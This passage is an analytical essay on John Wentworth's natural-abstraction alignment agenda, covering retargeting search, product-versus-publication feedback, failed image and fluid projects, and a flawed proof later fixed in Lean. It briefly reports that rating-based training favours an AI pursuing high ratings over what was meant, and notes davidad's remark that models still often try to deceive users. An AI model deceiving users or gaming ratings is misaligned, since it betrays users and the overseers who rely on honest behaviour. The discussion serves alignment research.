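### Building a goal from the concepts

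Wentworth does not think that the concepts in the goal have to be perfect. Suppose a stated goal P differs from what people really want, U, by at most ε for every possible outcome. Let p be the outcome that is best according to P, and u the one that is best according to U. Then

U(p) ≥ P(p) − ε ≥ P(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε,

so pursuing the stated goal costs at most 2ε. The danger is a goal that is roughly right in familiar circumstances and badly wrong elsewhere. His example is the Soviet nail factory that had to maximise the number of nails and so made useless tacks. A strong optimiser will look for exactly the circumstances where the approximation fails.

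This standard is hard to meet for the concepts people care about most. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans but less so for AIs, because they depend on how human minds work. Wentworth's answer to Soto suggests that a general AI would still learn about humour as a fact about humans, much as an anthropologist learns about a foreign custom. But the commenter also worried about what people will come to value as they grow wiser. That may depend on the details of human minds too, and a model of what people laugh at today would not be enough to predict it.

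The alignment researcher davidad is far more optimistic. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), davidad claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, frontier models grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. davidad suggests this happened because the most efficient way to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. The other participant denies that humans or models have found such an abstraction, and says models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt.

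davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in the exam, and doubts that existing benchmarks measure the abstraction well. davidad also says that talking to models restored this belief, and that some people should find this suspicious. The theorem suggests a more impersonal test. If you treat a model's answers to differently worded versions of a moral question as the chunks, redundancy requires each answer to reveal the same underlying judgement. Answers that change with the wording count against a natural latent, at least over those chunks.

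### Pointing the search at the goal

Even if an AI has the right concept, Wentworth does not expect ordinary training to make the AI pursue it. He gives about a 10% chance that rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear would be enough. He expects natural abstraction to hold in that scenario, but human raters make predictable mistakes, so the training favours an AI that pursues high ratings over one that pursues what the ratings were supposed to measure. Retargeting tries to avoid this by writing the goal directly into the AI.

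For that to work, the AI must have a general search process whose goal people can replace without ruining its abilities. Critics of the proposal think this is unlikely. Searching through plans takes a lot of computation, so an efficient system may consider only a few, and most of its intelligence will go into coming up with good ones. The chess program Stockfish, for example, does search, but its rules of thumb for winning and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use if you asked it to end up with as many pawns as possible.

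Wentworth expects the search in a general AI to be more flexible, because solving a hard problem means breaking it into subproblems and searching for solutions to each. In the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, a defender of the idea argued similarly that people can ask what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than those they make for their own goals.

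The defender's opponent accepted this for short periods, and thought that with a century or so of research, you might be able to make someone work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes. But if you wanted someone on a desert island with plenty of food to spend much of the next 50 years on one problem in number theory, they would sooner or later wonder why they were doing it. Removing the ability to ask such questions would probably also remove the ability to solve the problem. After several hours of thought, the opponent was somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but still doubted that you could give an AI human values this way.

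This is probably the weakest point in the chain. A convincing test would be to change the goal inside a trained planning system and see whether it pursues the new goal as skilfully and persistently as the old one. If general search turns out to be rare, Wentworth thinks the theory would still have made powerful interpretability possible.

### A bottleneck for many plans

Wentworth responds to doubts about particular steps by saying that he is not committed to this path. He looks for problems that block many different plans, since they probably also block plans nobody has thought of yet. An engineer trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not know which design would work, but would do well to build prototypes quickly and find ways to see the electric fields inside them.

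Wentworth thinks abstraction is such a problem. If you want a theory of things that copy themselves, such as bacteria, you first have to say what counts as a copy. If you want a tree to be healthy, and don't just want to believe that it is, you need a way to connect the tree in your head with the one in the garden. He estimates that 60–80% of philosophy is working out precisely what people mean by their concepts.

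Chan, Lang and Jenner found the general story plausible, but were not sure that a theory of abstraction was necessary or the best place to start. Wentworth replied that people would see the need after trying and failing to solve the underlying problems, a reply that gives outsiders little to check. Some plans also need much less than retargeting, which requires a reliable translation of the whole goal. If two AIs debate in front of a human judge, for example, even a crude tool that shows that one of them is thinking about pathogens could help.

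By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had moved their main focus away from natural latents and were looking for a new place to make progress. *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists several gaps in their understanding of how the world itself is structured. They do not know which representations are natural, or why diagrams of boxes and wires describe so many systems so well. Natural latents may identify the variables in a law, such as pressure and temperature, but they provide little information about the law that connects them. Wentworth and Lorell also do not know how to get efficiently from a high-level description back to a realistic low-level state.

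They understand even less about how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment, a question they call "wide open". Finding concepts in an AI depends on answering it. They still consider singular learning theory, or something like it, a necessary foundation. But one commenter pointed out that the theory's basic form describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network, while real training moves step by step from wherever it starts. By the commenter's rough estimate, if a solution has 1,000 interdependent parts that are useless until all are in place, the time to learn it grows like e^(1000c), for some constant c. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time grows only like e^(50c). What a network learns would then depend on the route it can take through training as well as on its environment, and two minds in the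 same world could take different routes.

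## Choosing a test of progress: products or publication

Most steps on that path are uncertain, so Wentworth needed a way to notice early if he was on the wrong track. In his grant application, he proposed doing this by building products. Habryka asked why he would not write up his proofs instead. Building a product takes a long time, and Habryka could not tell whether Wentworth mainly hoped to learn from it himself or to show other people a striking demonstration that they would adopt and scale up.

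In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Wentworth replied that he had spent years writing things up and almost nobody had usefully built on his technical work. He thought the latest results might do better, but couldn't say by how much. He also worried about "fork hazards", work that is dangerous to share in exactly the worlds where it is most useful. For example, if natural latents let people read and edit an AI's concepts, the same understanding might help someone build a more capable AI before anyone can control it. He hoped to learn more from products than from other people's comments on the mathematics. The products could be rough, because if the theory was as new as he believed, even a hacky one should do things no other product could.

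Habryka thought publication attracts collaborators and also makes the author's own beliefs more reliable. He thought people in this field rarely reach justified true beliefs without public argument. Wentworth agreed in principle, but said fewer than half a dozen people had ever usefully identified technical problems in his work. He often found problems himself while writing, but thought he could get that benefit in other ways. Habryka replied that six people seemed "kind of decent", and that he didn't know whether quantum mechanics or relativity had needed more.

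Habryka's reply is good where errors are concerned. If nobody builds on a result, it may be useless or badly explained, but a single careful reader can be enough to find a mistake in it. The fork hazard is also a weaker reason to avoid critics than it seems. Criticism is most valuable if the theory is wrong, and in that case publishing it does little harm, though Wentworth can't know in advance whether it is wrong. A product doesn't avoid the hazard either, because competitors who see a tool do something new learn that there is something to find. One reader asked how Wentworth would win customers' trust while giving away as few clues as possible. Wentworth and Lorell published the mathematics that December anyway.

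The products were to fall somewhere between a startup and the interactive web pages that Chris Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic releases with its research. Wentworth called making money "a super-useful feedback signal", but did not want to refocus his life on a company. A reader who had worked at a startup warned that it can be quite hard to do science and build a product at once, and would have been more optimistic if one person on the project had both deep knowledge of the science and experience building products. Another reader thought the standard of doing what nobody else can do was, if anything, too strict, and wanted funders to leave room for deep, private work.

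The reader who complained that the work was all random variables and diagrams wanted to see it used to find the abstractions inside a real language model such as GPT-2. Another reader gave an example that could serve as an experiment. Researchers would find where a language model that can play chess through text represents the board, then translate that representation into the grid of pieces that an ordinary chess program uses. If the translation is right, they could predict the model's moves from its internals. The experiment would not require customers, and anyone could see whether it had failed.

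### An image editor and a fluid simulator

Wentworth thought that natural latents had basically solved the biggest problem with his mathematics, its poor handling of approximation, and that it was time to put the theory into practice. He and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor built on a standard image-generating network. Unlike similar earlier tools, it would edit natural latents inside the network, which they hoped would match human concepts better, so that a user could, for instance, move one person's head.

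They called their approach a speedrun because they tried the easiest and hackiest thing at each step. They hoped that the problem would turn out to be easy, or that failure would at least teach them something. The editor did not work very well, and they got little useful feedback from it. At the end of 2024 they called the project "a pretty major mistake".

The speedrun probably made the failure hard to learn from, because the fault could lie in the theory, the method for finding latents, or any of the shortcuts. Only a success would have been very informative. A tool that doesn't work is also unlikely to attract customers, so Wentworth had little chance of getting the market signal he wanted.

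In a comment, Wentworth compared the editor with an earlier experiment on a small network that generates handwritten digits, which he had said worked quite well. The two succeeded to about the same degree, but he had judged the earlier one by a much lower standard, wanting only to move anything at all in a natural way. The reader who raised the subject reminded him that he had warned two years before that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can be a sign of a theory losing touch with reality. Wentworth replied that the practical work had since been about as hard as he expected. But two more years of theory had not yet made a visible practical difference, although the newer network was also harder to work with.

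Later in 2024 they spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. To simulate a fluid with less computing, you track summaries, such as the average velocity in each region, and a person usually has to choose the summaries and write code for each scale. A good theory of abstraction should make it possible to find them automatically, and Wentworth thought the ideal version would make existing simulators obsolete. This is a better test than the image editor in one respect, because you can measure a simulator's accuracy for a given amount of computing, whereas judging whether an edit to a picture is natural is partly a matter of taste. By the end of the year the project had produced nothing notable, and they were working on another image generator.

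They had chosen images over language because Wentworth wants to understand the patterns in the world that a network learns, and text is already a human description of the world. If the words "human" and "dog" often occur together, that is a fact about texts, and inferring something about people and their pets from it takes more work. A generator trained on photographs shows more directly where dogs tend to be in relation to people. Wentworth thought the whole field's focus on language models was a mistake.

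Several readers disagreed. One said that an image is a messy grid of coloured dots that shows a scene from one angle, while text comes already sorted into useful concepts like "chair". For Wentworth this was a reason to avoid text, because the sorting is what he most wants to understand. Another reader expected the general laws of how networks learn to be much the same for images and text. Wentworth's choice makes sense if you want a theory of how the world is structured, but it puts off the test his critics had asked for. Even a successful image editor would not have shown whether anyone could find natural latents in a language model.

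The lack of a working test mattered for the schedule too. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track, and they were counting partly on practical feedback to get there. In 2025 their main focus shifted to finding a new approach, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes a different source of feedback. They study many ordinary physical systems and check how their mathematics applies. This can expose a bad theory, but they choose the systems and judge the fit themselves, so it is less independent than feedback from a customer or critic.

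One commenter on that update compared them to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. Another commenter thought they understood some toy cases a bit better than before and now believed they were close to a definitive theory of concepts.

### A proof and its readers

Publication had its own trial in 2025, with a theorem about two kinds of natural latent. A *deterministic* natural latent is the kind defined in the 2025 paper, which either chunk alone very nearly determines. A *stochastic* natural latent also mediates between the chunks, but either chunk alone only has to tell you nearly as much about it as both chunks together. For an allowed error ε, the redundancy conditions are:

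- Stochastic: I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε
- Deterministic: H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε

Here H(Λ | X1) is your uncertainty about Λ after you see X1, and I(Λ; X2 | X1) is how much of that uncertainty X2 would remove.

In the Carol's coin example, the bias is far from deterministic because neither batch of flips reveals its exact value. The median is nearly deterministic, but it leaves much of the correlation unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that some compromise always works almost as well as the original latent.

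Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove this conjecture because stochastic latents are easier to find in data, while deterministic ones exclude irrelevant noise and so give cleaner guarantees. They had used stochastic latents in a 2024 paper to keep it general, but later called the paper mediocre because an ugly caveat applied to everything in it. A proof would let them drop the caveat without losing generality. The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case.

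That August they posted their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, showing that the deterministic latent's error was at most about nine times the stochastic one's. They said they expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going ...". Readers congratulated them, and one who had not been excited by the agenda's other recent results took the proof as evidence that deeper progress was possible.

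The proof relied on a lemma that Wentworth and Lorell had published as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to the lemma, if you replace the latent with a new one, drawn at random from the original's probability distribution given one chunk, the new latent is still nearly redundant. To prove this, they argued that they only had to check cases with tiny errors, because you can shrink the errors in any case by making the latent blank most of the time. For tiny errors, they replaced their usual measure with a squared distance, which is much easier to work with.

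But this replacement is accurate only if the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome, and shrinking both probabilities doesn't change their ratio. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 4% and the other gives it 1%, the first is still four times as large after both are divided by a million.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. When the proof appeared, they decided to work through it and look for a better factor. They found the flaw after about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In October they posted a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. One of them had spent a full day trying to trace it to a numerical error. With Lorell's help, they found other counterexamples in which the error grew without limit. Wentworth and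 Lorell had already found similar counterexamples themselves but had attributed them to numerical error.

This strongly supports what Habryka had said about publishing. The people who most needed the evidence against the lemma already had it but had explained it away, and outsiders had to use high-precision arithmetic to establish that it was real. But the proof had been public for almost two months by then, and one reader had tried to find a way around part of the argument without noticing that another part was broken. Two people found the flaw only by checking the proof line by line, and publication does not guarantee that anyone will do that.

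Wentworth and Lorell at first thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The damage turned out to be smaller. The theorem that Wentworth had explained to Habryka in 2023 does not use the lemma, and Wentworth and Lorell prove its 2025 version separately. They did lose the assurance that a stochastic latent found in data has a deterministic counterpart that is nearly as good.

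About two weeks later, Lorell (2025) proved a version of the lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, using a different measure of the errors. Lorell was not sure the new measure was the right one. A reader preferred the old one because it measures how much worse predictions are when made with the wrong model, which minds have a reason to keep low.

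Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture. Harwood reported that the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than twice the error of the best stochastic one, and the largest ratio found in further searches was about 1.82. They could not prove that the ratio always stays small, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might be able to in a year or two.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell posted a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that for any two finite observables there is a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most 1771 times those of any stochastic latent. Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company".

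One reader pointed out that an AI can prove something other than what you intended. Another had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and a little extra code extended Lorell's proof to that version. Outside contributors, working with AI models, cut the factor from 1771 to 698 and then to 96. One of them extended the result to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on their number. The same contributor also raised the lower limit for the factor to about 1.95.

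A factor of 96 is still too large to be useful in familiar cases. For Carol's coin, with two batches of 1,000 flips and the bias as the stochastic latent, the errors total about one bit, half a bit for each redundancy condition. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. But a constant latent, which carries no information, has an error of only about 3.9 bits, the information the two batches share. A factor close to 2 would give a useful guarantee here.

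The discussion also produced a counterexample to a stronger version of the theorem, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Suppose X2 is a noisy copy of a random bit X1, and a stochastic latent reveals X1 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates slightly better than a constant and has a small redundancy error. Any deterministic latent that mediates better than a constant has at least 100 times that redundancy error. The contributor who had hoped for the stronger version accepted the counterexample and began looking for a weaker version.

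The same contributor had used a lot of computing power on the problem but did not think it was particularly important for the wider agenda. Another expected a bound close to the true value to reveal more about the problem's structure than a loose one would.

One serious attempt at each kind of test is too little evidence to conclude that publication works and products don't. A stranger can check whether a proof is valid without knowing whether it matters. The image editor was meant to answer a harder question, whether the theory describes anything that real networks learn, and none of the work on the proof addresses that. Wentworth and Lorell might have learned more from a slower attempt with a clear measure of success, like the chess experiment.

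Machine checking also weakens one reason Habryka gave in 2023 for publishing. A researcher who worries about fork hazards can now check a proof in Lean without showing it to anyone. But Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, and it took other people to question whether this proof was worth so much effort.
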